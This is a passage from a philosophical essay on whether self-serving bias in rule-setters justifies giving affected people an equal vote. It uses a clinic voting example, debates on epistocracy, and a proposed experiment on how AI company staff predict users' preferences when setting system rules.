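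Feedback can also hide disagreement. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho, 2026) found that people disagree outright about how human-like a system should be and how strict its limits should be. Nearly everyone values truthfulness, but people mean different and sometimes conflicting things by it. Training on pooled preferences lets the majority's view override the minority's. Even with excellent average data, a developer could misjudge people with unusual preferences, just as relatives misjudged stroke patients who wanted something unusual.

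Review by colleagues should catch careless mistakes and some personal quirks. It will do less about assumptions the whole team shares, especially if people think those who agree with them are objective, as participants in the Afghanistan study did. Suppose 70 per cent of users want the painkiller dose, and ten staff members' guesses range from 30 to 60 per cent, with an average of 45. If they discuss it and settle on the average, they avoid the worst guess but are still 25 points too low.

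Written reasons for a rule probably help more if they include the arguments against it, as the lists of weaknesses did in the mock lawsuit. There is no obvious reason why a document that only defends the company's choice would work in the same way. Publishing it could still help, because an outsider may raise an objection that the staff missed.

AI staff probably mispredict some users and notice this less often than they think. It is much less clear that these errors favour the staff, or that they get through all the checks between a staff member's opinion and the finished system. Companies also differ, and a general finding about people can't show which companies use their checks well.

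### A direct test

An experiment could settle much of this. It should recruit people from several companies who write principles, draft rating instructions or decide what a system is trained to do. AI researchers who set no rules and members of the public would answer the same questions for comparison. Without these two groups, a large error among the staff might show only that the questions were hard.

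Each participant would see perhaps 40 situations like the painkiller question. Some should concern the matters people disagree about most, such as strict limits and human-like behaviour. For each situation she would say what she would want for herself, what rule she would set, and what percentage of the public she thinks would want each option. She would also make predictions for particular groups, such as Germans, people over 70 and people who can't easily see a doctor. The researchers would pay participants for accurate predictions. They would put the same situations to a large representative sample that included people who don't use AI. For some questions they could reuse answers the public has already given, such as those Jungherr and Rauchfleisch collected.

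Suppose 60 per cent of the public want the dose, but staff who want it guess 70 per cent on average and staff who prefer the referral guess 40. Both groups err towards their own preference, and their average guesses are 30 points apart. Staff have data on millions of users, so such a gap is harder to excuse in them than in students guessing about their peers. A gap as large as the one among ordinary participants would therefore count against the staff.

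The misprediction premise would be well supported if the staff predicted no better than ordinary people, or no better than someone who assumed that everyone agreed with them. If their errors leaned towards their own preferences, that would support the projection premise as well. If they predicted the majority's views accurately but those of people over 70 poorly, that would suggest a narrower problem, which better surveys might fix. If their predictions were within a few points for every group and the errors had no consistent direction, the general findings would not apply to this part of their work.

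To study impartiality, the researchers would ask each participant how much her own preferences had influenced her predictions, and how much her colleagues' preferences had influenced theirs. They could then compare her answer about herself with how far her predictions actually leaned toward her preferences. A participant whose predictions leaned heavily but who thought they hadn't would be the clearest case of what Christiano describes. Someone whose predictions leaned just as much but who said so would be easier to help, because she would presumably accept a check on them.

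Testing the discounting premise needs a separate part of the study. In one version of a scenario, a software engineer might lose a day's work because of a wrong answer, and in another version a cleaner might lose one. If the staff called the engineer's loss worse, they would be favouring people like themselves. The researchers should also ask people who had lost a day's work this way how bad it was, since losing a day's pay may hurt the cleaner more.

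Half of the staff could be given access to the public's answers for earlier situations. The researchers would record who looked, as they did with the button in Cologne, and whether those who looked then changed their rules. This would help to show whether a company's internal checks work. If staff looked, became accurate and wrote rules to match what they had learned, a good survey might do much of what Christiano wants from a vote. If they looked and kept their rules, the problem would be how they weigh other people's wishes, or a considered view that those wishes are mistaken.

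To separate those last two possibilities, researchers need to know what is good for people as well as what they say they want. Researchers could randomly give users the strict or the permissive version for a month, and ask the staff beforehand which users would be better off. The staff might predict this well even if they had predicted people's stated preferences badly, for instance because they know how often the system gets doses wrong.

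The hardest part would be finding participants, because few people do this work. Even a good study might have only 30 or 40 of them, and the companies most willing to take part may be the ones with the least to fear. O'Donovan and colleagues worry that researchers will find it harder to hear from AI staff as companies come to dominate the field. But a company could do a simple version itself by asking the staff who write the rules to put their predictions in a sealed file before its next survey of users.

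## From biased judgment to an equal say: does the argument go through?

Suppose an AI company ran that test and found that its staff's predictions leaned towards their own preferences without their noticing. It would not follow that users should vote on the company's rules. The argument from biased judgment to an equal say has four steps:

1. People who set rules for others judge with a bias towards themselves.
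2. They can't reliably detect or remove this bias on their own.
3. The people affected can correct it only if they have power over the decision.
4. So each of them must have an equal say.

The experiments support only a modest version of the first step, because people favour themselves when some kinds of harm are at stake but not others. The experiments support most of the second step, although listing the weaknesses in one's own case helped in the mock lawsuit. Philosophers have aimed most of their objections at the last two steps, which psychologists have hardly tested.

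### Correcting bias without votes

The managers of a town's only clinic could try to correct their bias without giving patients any votes. They could survey the patients, but they might ignore the answers or give them little weight. They could also appoint a board of people from different parts of town, which would bring in knowledge the managers lack. But they would probably appoint people who seemed reasonable to them, and people tend to find those who agree with them reasonable.

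An outside reviewer may be the most promising substitute. People are quick to notice bias in others, so the bias blind spot is an advantage here, and the reviewer has no decision of her own to defend. But the managers can ignore her unless she can overturn their decisions, and even then the patients have no power. So the evidence supports a weaker third step, that somebody other than the value-setter needs enough power to enforce a correction.

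Beath, Christia and Enikolopov (2017), in *Direct democracy and resource allocation*, come closest to a direct test of votes against consultation. They randomly assigned 250 Afghan villages to choose their projects by secret ballot or at consultation meetings. The ballots reduced local elites' influence over which projects the villages chose and where they put them. This is better evidence for the correction premise than comparisons of people with and without the vote, because the villages without a ballot were still consulted. But a project that the elites didn't choose isn't necessarily better for everyone else. The secrecy may also have mattered more than the equal votes, because villagers at a meeting have to speak in front of powerful neighbours. An anonymous survey might have had some of the same effect.

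Villagers who voted also thought better of their local government, but a comparison of votes with consultation should rest mainly on what the villages built. In *Democracy and Scientific Expertise*, Trout (2013) cites the psychologist Tom Tyler's work on what makes people feel heard. People who feel heard tend to call a procedure legitimate even when the result goes against their interests, so Trout insists that being heard matters at least as much as feeling heard.

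### Biased voters

The participants in the bias experiments were mostly students, travellers and online volunteers, who are more like voters than rulers. So if the evidence counts against rulers, it counts against voters too. The philosopher Jason Brennan makes this point in *Judgments of Superiority*, an excerpt from his book *Against Democracy* published by Bleeding Heart Libertarians. He defends epistocracy, in which people who know more about politics have more political power. Brennan argues that if Christiano is worried about self-serving bias, he should compare institutions and pick whichever works better, which might be epistocracy.

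One reply is that voters' biases favor different outcomes, while the biases of a small group of rulers mostly favor the same ones. This is true when voters have different interests and no group can win alone, but not when most voters share a bias.

Another reply is that people reason better together than alone. Farrell (2023), in *No-Bullshit Democracy*, presents a paper he wrote with the psychologist Hugo Mercier and the political theorist Melissa Schwartzberg. They argue that people are biased when they look for arguments for their own side, but fairly good at judging other people's arguments. In Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, which sceptics about democracy often cite, participants went along with a group's obviously false answers, but almost nobody did so when they could answer privately.

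According to the paper, groups need certain conditions to reason well. Their members must disagree but share some common ground, and the group must be large enough for a range of views but small enough for proper discussion. Equal votes alone don't create those conditions among a country's voters, and a mixed board of twelve might meet them better. This work is therefore a good reply to the claim that biased people can't solve problems together, but it supports equal votes only indirectly.

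Brennan's alternative has a similar problem, because knowing more doesn't make people less partisan. Gibbons (2022), in *Is Epistocracy Irrational?*, reviews evidence that better-informed citizens are more attached to their party. In experiments by Milton Lodge and Charles Taber, better-informed participants were more likely to seek out arguments they already agreed with and spent more effort attacking the others. Paul Gunn's *Against Epistocracy* concludes that there is little reason to expect experts' mistakes to do less damage than voters'.

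Gibbons, who defends epistocracy, replies that psychology can't show which institutions would perform better, and that someone would have to measure this. He suggests giving better-informed people more power only where this has reliably improved results. That is fair, but people would first have to agree on what counts as an improvement. A clinic that cuts its waiting list by refusing home visits has improved by one measure and got worse by another, and the people choosing the measure have interests too.

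Christiano claims that nobody can confirm equal treatment by inspecting results. Brennan answers that "to see" is a success verb, so nobody can see a ghost unless there is one. If epistocracy produces more just laws, he argues, citizens of a democracy only think they see justice being done. But they do see that nobody's vote counted for more than theirs. Brennan thinks this equality has nothing to do with justice unless the results are good, while Christiano thinks it is part of justice, and better experiments on bias won't settle that disagreement.

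Brennan also attacks the first step. He says voters overwhelmingly support what they take to be the national interest, and that the interests political scientists attribute to them don't predict how they vote. This is a good objection if bias means selfishness. But the Cologne architects had nothing to gain and still made rules that suited people like themselves. Adam Lovett's "Voter Motivation", in the Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy (2022), reviews evidence that Americans often vote out of loyalty to a group, such as a church, a race or a party, which suggests another way for unselfish voters to be partial.

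Lovett traces this theory of group loyalty to Henri Tajfel's experiments of the late 1960s. Tajfel told participants only that they shared a taste for one of two painters, then let them divide money among the others. They tended to give their own group more, even when a different division would have given everyone more. Giving extra votes to one social class could therefore benefit that class even if no voter were selfish. Equal votes don't remove group loyalty, but they don't give one group an added advantage.

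### Voters who misjudge their own good

The own-interest premise, that people understand their own interests better than others do, seems to fit badly with everyday paternalism. Many people support taxes on sugary drinks or compulsory pension saving because they think people make predictable mistakes about their own good. Brennan and Freiman (2022), in *Why Paternalists Must Endorse Epistocracy*, argue that anyone who reasons this way should also be willing to restrict people's votes for their own good.

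They think the case is stronger for votes than for shopping. A smoker bears most of the harm of smoking, but one vote hardly ever changes an election, so a voter has little reason to check her facts. An opponent could say that a single bad vote therefore does no harm either. Their answer, quoted in the economist Bryan Caplan's newsletter Bet On It, compares voters to a hundred marathon runners heading for a bridge that can hold only ten people. No single runner will make much difference to whether it collapses, but if nobody can warn them, it is still right to close the bridge.

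Caplan's extract also gives four conditions, from the philosopher Sarah Conly, for forcing people to do what is good for them:

- The activity must be against their long-term interests, judged by their own values.
- The interference must tend to succeed.
- Its benefits must outweigh its costs.
- Nothing milder would work as well.

The first condition is hard to meet when restricting votes. An official who decides whose votes go against their interests needs to know what people value in housing, schools, policing and war, while one who taxes cigarettes needs to know little more about smokers' values than that most of them don't want to die early. Officials often get even their constituents' opinions wrong. Voters can also repeal a cigarette tax they dislike, but people who lose their votes can't vote to repeal the restriction.

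Brennan and Freiman have a good answer to Christiano's proposal that institutions should spread free political information. They say that if information were enough for voters, it should be enough for shoppers, yet people who know the dangers of smoking still smoke. Their argument doesn't affect people who reject paternalism towards both voters and consumers, and Brennan and Freiman don't necessarily support either kind. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Consistent Paternalists Should Back Restrictions on Voters, Too*, the law professor Ilya Somin points out that democracies already restrict voting by competence, since they exclude children and make immigrants pass a civics test to become citizens. He adds that officials could use such restrictions against minorities, a danger Brennan and Freiman don't discuss, but says that paternalism towards consumers has an equally bad record.

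People can know best what they want and still know less than an expert about how to get it, like the patients who overestimated their chances of surviving resuscitation. Trout finds it patronising to ask citizens to judge a technical plan for storing nuclear waste just so that they feel included. He thinks they can leave such questions to experts, as they leave pipes to a plumber, and vote on the procedure or on who will decide for them. Christiano also accepts a division of labour, in which citizens choose society's aims and experts have more influence over how to reach them.

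### Three groups and one clinic

Even if the people affected need some power, they may not need equal power. Suppose that 60 per cent of the clinic's patients are office workers, 30 per cent are retired and 10 per cent work nights. The clinic can afford one extra session a day and has to choose a time for it. It also has to decide whether to move from the town centre to a retail park, which is easier to reach by car. The managers could leave both decisions to a board of ten office workers who reflect the opinions of office workers in general, or they could give every patient one vote on each question.

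| | Share of patients | Preferred time for the session | Want to move | Want to stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office workers | 60% | evening | 42% | 18% |
| Retired people | 30% | morning | 0% | 30% |
| Night workers | 10% | early afternoon | 0% | 10% |
| Board of ten office workers | | evening (10 votes to 0) | 7 votes | 3 votes |
| Equal vote of all patients | | evening (60%) | 42% | 58% |

The board and the equal vote both choose an evening session. That might save each office worker one hour a month, while an afternoon session would save each night worker ten. For every 100 patients, the evening session would save 60 hours in total and the afternoon session 100, so a manager who only counted hours would choose the afternoon. The equal vote doesn't correct the office workers' bias here, because it gives each person the same say however much they have at stake. Christiano's limits on what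 a majority may do wouldn't help the night workers either, since nobody has a basic right to an afternoon appointment.

The board votes 7 to 3 to move the clinic out of the centre, although only 42 per cent of patients want to move. Its members needn't be selfish or careless to decide this way. They represent the largest group accurately, and most of that group drives. In the equal vote, patients choose to stay by 58 to 42.

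The equal vote also gives the night workers something to bargain with. If they changed sides, the vote would be 52 to 48 in favour of moving the clinic. If the drivers care more about the move than about the evening session, they have a reason to offer the night workers an afternoon session in return for their votes, and the patients who want the clinic to stay have a reason to match the offer. A board of office workers would not have needed to ask the night workers what they wanted.

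Equal votes therefore protect a small group when the largest group is divided, and may do nothing for it when the largest group is united. Discussion could still help by teaching the office workers what the night workers' hours are like, but only if the office workers are willing to listen.

### Extra votes for better judgment

The third step doesn't rule out giving every patient a vote and some patients two. Suppose the office workers are nearly all graduates, and the clinic gives them two votes each because it thinks they understand health services better. The vote on the move becomes 84 for and 76 against. Everybody still has some power, but the extra votes reverse the decision.

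Estlund argues that such a scheme need not treat anyone's interests as less important. The clinic could sincerely explain that it wants to serve everyone equally, and that graduates are better at working out how. Christiano answers that any choice of supposed experts will be controversial, so some people will have reason to doubt that the experts will respect their interests. Estlund thinks this isn't enough, because Christiano needs people to have reason to suspect a bias against particular interests, not just frequent mistakes. Estlund isn't sure that the differences between graduates and others justify that suspicion.

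The psychological evidence supports Christiano's argument here. The graduates could favour themselves just by assuming that other people are like them, or ought to be, as some of the Cologne architects seem to have done. The retired patients can therefore accept that the graduates mean well and still have good reason to expect them to choose the retail park. But the evidence comes mainly from small decisions by students and doesn't show how large the bias would be among thousands of graduates who disagree with each other.

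Finding the right people is also a problem. *Finding the Epistocrats* (2022) argues that political competence includes moral knowledge and the motivation to act on it, which a voting exam can't fully test. Moraro (2018), in *Against Epistocracy*, makes a related objection that Brennan confuses competence with trustworthiness. A graduate could know a lot about health services and still not be someone the night workers should trust with their appointments.

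*Equality, Bias, and the Right to an Equal Say* argues that unequal votes could satisfy both of Christiano's requirements, publicity and equality, if the system had two stages. In one version, a clinic's patients might first vote, with one vote each, on whether some of them should have extra votes and who should get them. They would then use the weighted votes for the clinic's ordinary decisions. Anybody could check that the extra votes had been approved in an equal vote.

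This is a serious objection, because publicity alone doesn't seem to exclude such a scheme. But the first vote would ask people to judge who is less biased, and the blind spot experiments suggest they do this badly. The office workers might sincerely vote themselves the extra votes by 60 to 40. The other patients could see that the first vote was equal, but they would be at a disadvantage in every later decision, including decisions nobody had foreseen.

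A defender could reply that every representative democracy has two stages, since people with equal votes elect officials who have far more power than they do. Landa and Pevnick (2019) similarly argue that well-designed elections can themselves put a particularly competent group in charge. On their view, this avoids the usual objections to epistocracy, that people disagree about who is competent and that the chosen group would have an unrepresentative background. The main difference from the two-stage scheme is that voters can remove their representatives at the next election, with equal votes. If patients could remove the extra votes in the same way, the scheme would be much less threatening and much closer to what Christiano defends.

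Some philosophers defend a more modest requirement. *Having Enough of a Say* (2025) argues that a person can object to grave political inequality because some people don't have enough of a say, without believing that everyone should have an equal one. If each night worker had half a vote, the clinic would still stay in the centre, by 53 to 42, so half a vote might seem enough. But the night workers would have lost their bargaining power, because the move would fail by 47 to 48 even if they changed sides. How much of a say is enough depends on how everyone else votes, which nobody knows in advance. This is a practical reason to prefer equal votes, though it doesn't show that slightly unequal votes are unjust in themselves.

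A coin toss also gives everybody equal influence, because nobody has any. Estlund uses this to argue that equality can't be what makes democracy valuable. Christiano replies that it makes no sense to want an equal share of something without also wanting more of it, so equality requires the highest equal level. Estlund's counterexample is three friends who don't much mind which film they see and would accept a random choice, but would insist on equal votes if they voted. Whoever is right, the argument from bias gives a separate reason to reject the coin toss. A coin toss can stop a value-setter's mistakes from favouring anybody, but it can't correct them, because it carries no information about what anyone needs.

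### Equal standing without bias

Christiano has another reply that doesn't seem to depend on bias. Suppose an outside reviewer established that the clinic's managers had served every group equally well for ten years. The patients would no longer need votes to correct anything, but Christiano thinks they would still have an interest in being recognised as equals.

Li (2022), in *Why Egalitarian Distributive Justice Needs Equal Suffrage*, supports a view of this kind against the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin. Dworkin thought that a fair distribution of resources already treats citizens as equals. He defended equal votes because, for historical reasons, people see them as a declaration that everyone has equal standing. This defence would not apply in a society where people saw them differently. As evidence, he noted that people accept electoral districts of slightly different sizes, which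 give some votes more weight, without feeling insulted.

Li objects that the symbol either has moral force or it doesn't. If it doesn't, the people who campaigned for the vote had no sound moral reason to. If it does, something has to give it that force. An opponent might compare votes to black clothes at funerals, which show respect only by convention. But votes lead to laws that the state enforces. Li thinks citizens can therefore demand a moral justification for how the state distributes votes, and that "because people feel like it" isn't one.

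This shows that unequal votes need a justification, but Brennan thinks he has one. He believes his plumber is better at plumbing than he is, without thinking the plumber is a better person. If somebody is choking in a shop, a doctor who is there should step forward, and nobody should feel insulted. Brennan thinks citizens who know more about politics should likewise be able to claim more power.

The comparison works best where everybody wants the same result, as they do when someone is choking. But Brennan explicitly defines political judgment to include judging what a government should aim at, as well as how to get there. Telling the night workers that they are worse judges of what the clinic is for is more personal than telling them they are worse at plumbing. Even so, Christiano's case for equal standing relies partly on people's tendency to be biased. Without it, those who have no say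 would have to rely on the claim that deciding together is valuable in itself, a claim Brennan rejects.

### The theorist's own bias

The premise that people are biased also applies to anyone who uses it to argue for an equal say. If sincere people judge in their own favour and can't tell, a philosopher who has concluded that justice requires equal votes could be doing the same.

A sweeping version of this worry defeats itself. If bias made every judgment worthless, the judgment that people are biased would be worthless too, and nobody would have a reason to doubt the philosopher. The experiments also don't depend on anyone's claim to be impartial, because researchers assigned roles at random, compared guesses with real answers and sometimes published results that counted against their own theory. Other people can repeat the work, and some have.

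The choice of evidence is a more realistic problem. Someone who wants to defend democracy may remember the lawsuit experiment, in which people favoured themselves, and forget the electric shock experiment, in which they spared strangers. Farrell and his co-authors admit that experts, "and for that matter ourselves", can seize on convenient facts and explain away awkward ones. Philosophers presumably enjoy argument more than most people do, so they may also overestimate how much others want to spend time on collective decisions. Researchers could test this by asking people what kind of say they want and what they would give up for it.

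Kelly's test for a suspicious conclusion is whether it suits the person who draws it, and this can be applied to both sides. A professor who defends extra votes for the well informed would probably receive some. One who defends equal votes gives those up, but may gain from a system that rewards people who argue well. So the test makes Brennan's position look more suspicious on votes, and perhaps Christiano's on discussion, but it can't show that either position is wrong.

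The worry is a real difficulty for Christiano because his claim that equal votes are the right sign of equal regard is as open to dispute as whether the laws treat everyone equally. Citizens can check that a procedure gives each person one vote, but they can't check in the same way that justice requires equal votes.

### Choosing values for AI systems

The same problem comes up in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (Steingrüber and Baum, 2025). They separate the technical problem of making an AI system follow rules from the problem of deciding what the rules should be. People could decide by an approach they call epistocratic, which relies on moral theories or experts, or by a democratic one, in which everybody affected has a say. Training a system on people's ratings is not democratic in itself, because that depends on who chose the raters and wrote their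 instructions.

A supporter of the democratic approach might argue that experts are biased, so people would be better off deciding for themselves. Steingrüber and Baum find this plausible but incomplete. Supporters have to estimate the risk of expert bias and show that democratic methods don't run the same risk. They also have to say whether people are typically better off with a say or only in certain cases, and explain why people sometimes seem to vote against their own interests. Steingrüber and Baum give Brexit as a possible example of such a vote.

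It is reasonable to ask for an estimate, but nobody can give one yet. It is too strict to require that democratic methods avoid the risk completely, since voters project their own views too. It should be enough for the democratic method to make smaller mistakes, or mistakes that fall less heavily on the same people. Suppose staff chose rules for 100 situations like the painkiller question, and 20 turned out badly for users, 15 of them for users who can't easily see a doctor. A vote that also produced 20 bad rules, but spread the harm evenly across users, would be no more accurate but much fairer.

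Supporters could also claim that large groups find the right answer more often. They usually cite Condorcet's jury theorem, which concerns majority votes on a question with a correct answer. If 101 voters each have a 55 per cent chance of being right, independently of one another, the majority will be right about 84 per cent of the time, and the chance approaches certainty as the group grows. But if each has only a 45 per cent chance, the majority will be wrong about 84 per cent of the time. A bias that most voters share can therefore make a large group less reliable than one person, and it also breaks the assumption that they judge independently. Steingrüber and Baum add that experts could vote among themselves and cite the same theorem. Applying the theorem to moral questions also assumes that they have correct answers, and people often support democratic methods because they doubt that.

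Steingrüber and Baum find more promise in the argument that a company may be coercing people when its system restricts what they can do according to values they don't share. This argument doesn't depend on bias. One of their examples is an AI assistant that refuses to buy meat. Whether this is coercion depends on the user's alternatives. If she can easily switch to another assistant or buy the meat herself, she is no more coerced than she would be by a shop that sells only vegan food. But she may be coerced if the assistant is her only practical way to shop.

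Even then, supporters of a vote would have to show that it can justify the coercion. People might object to the voting rules, and a second vote on the rules would raise the same question. Rules that everyone accepted might be too few and too vague to control the system. Experts may have their own justification, such as a method that weights each moral theory by how likely it is to be true and then chooses the option with the best total score. But somebody has to set the weights, and a person who trusts her own moral views will tend to give them a large one.

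Steingrüber and Baum suggest combining expert judgment with public participation and preventing any one system from becoming unavoidable. Experts could, for example, add considerations that the public had missed. For the painkiller question, doctors could establish which doses are dangerous, while the public decides how much risk is worth accepting for a quicker answer. But whoever divides the question this way could let their own preferences influence the division, for instance by classing the inconvenience of a referral as a medical matter. So the public would need some say over the division too.

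The case for an equal vote is weakest for a chatbot with many competitors, because its users can leave and have very different stakes in how it behaves. People it affects who didn't choose to use it, such as illustrators whose pictures a company used to train it, can't leave in the same way, but their stakes are also unequal. The case is much stronger for a system that a government makes everybody use, for example to apply for benefits or appeal against a tax bill, because its users can't go elsewhere and most are already voters in the same state.
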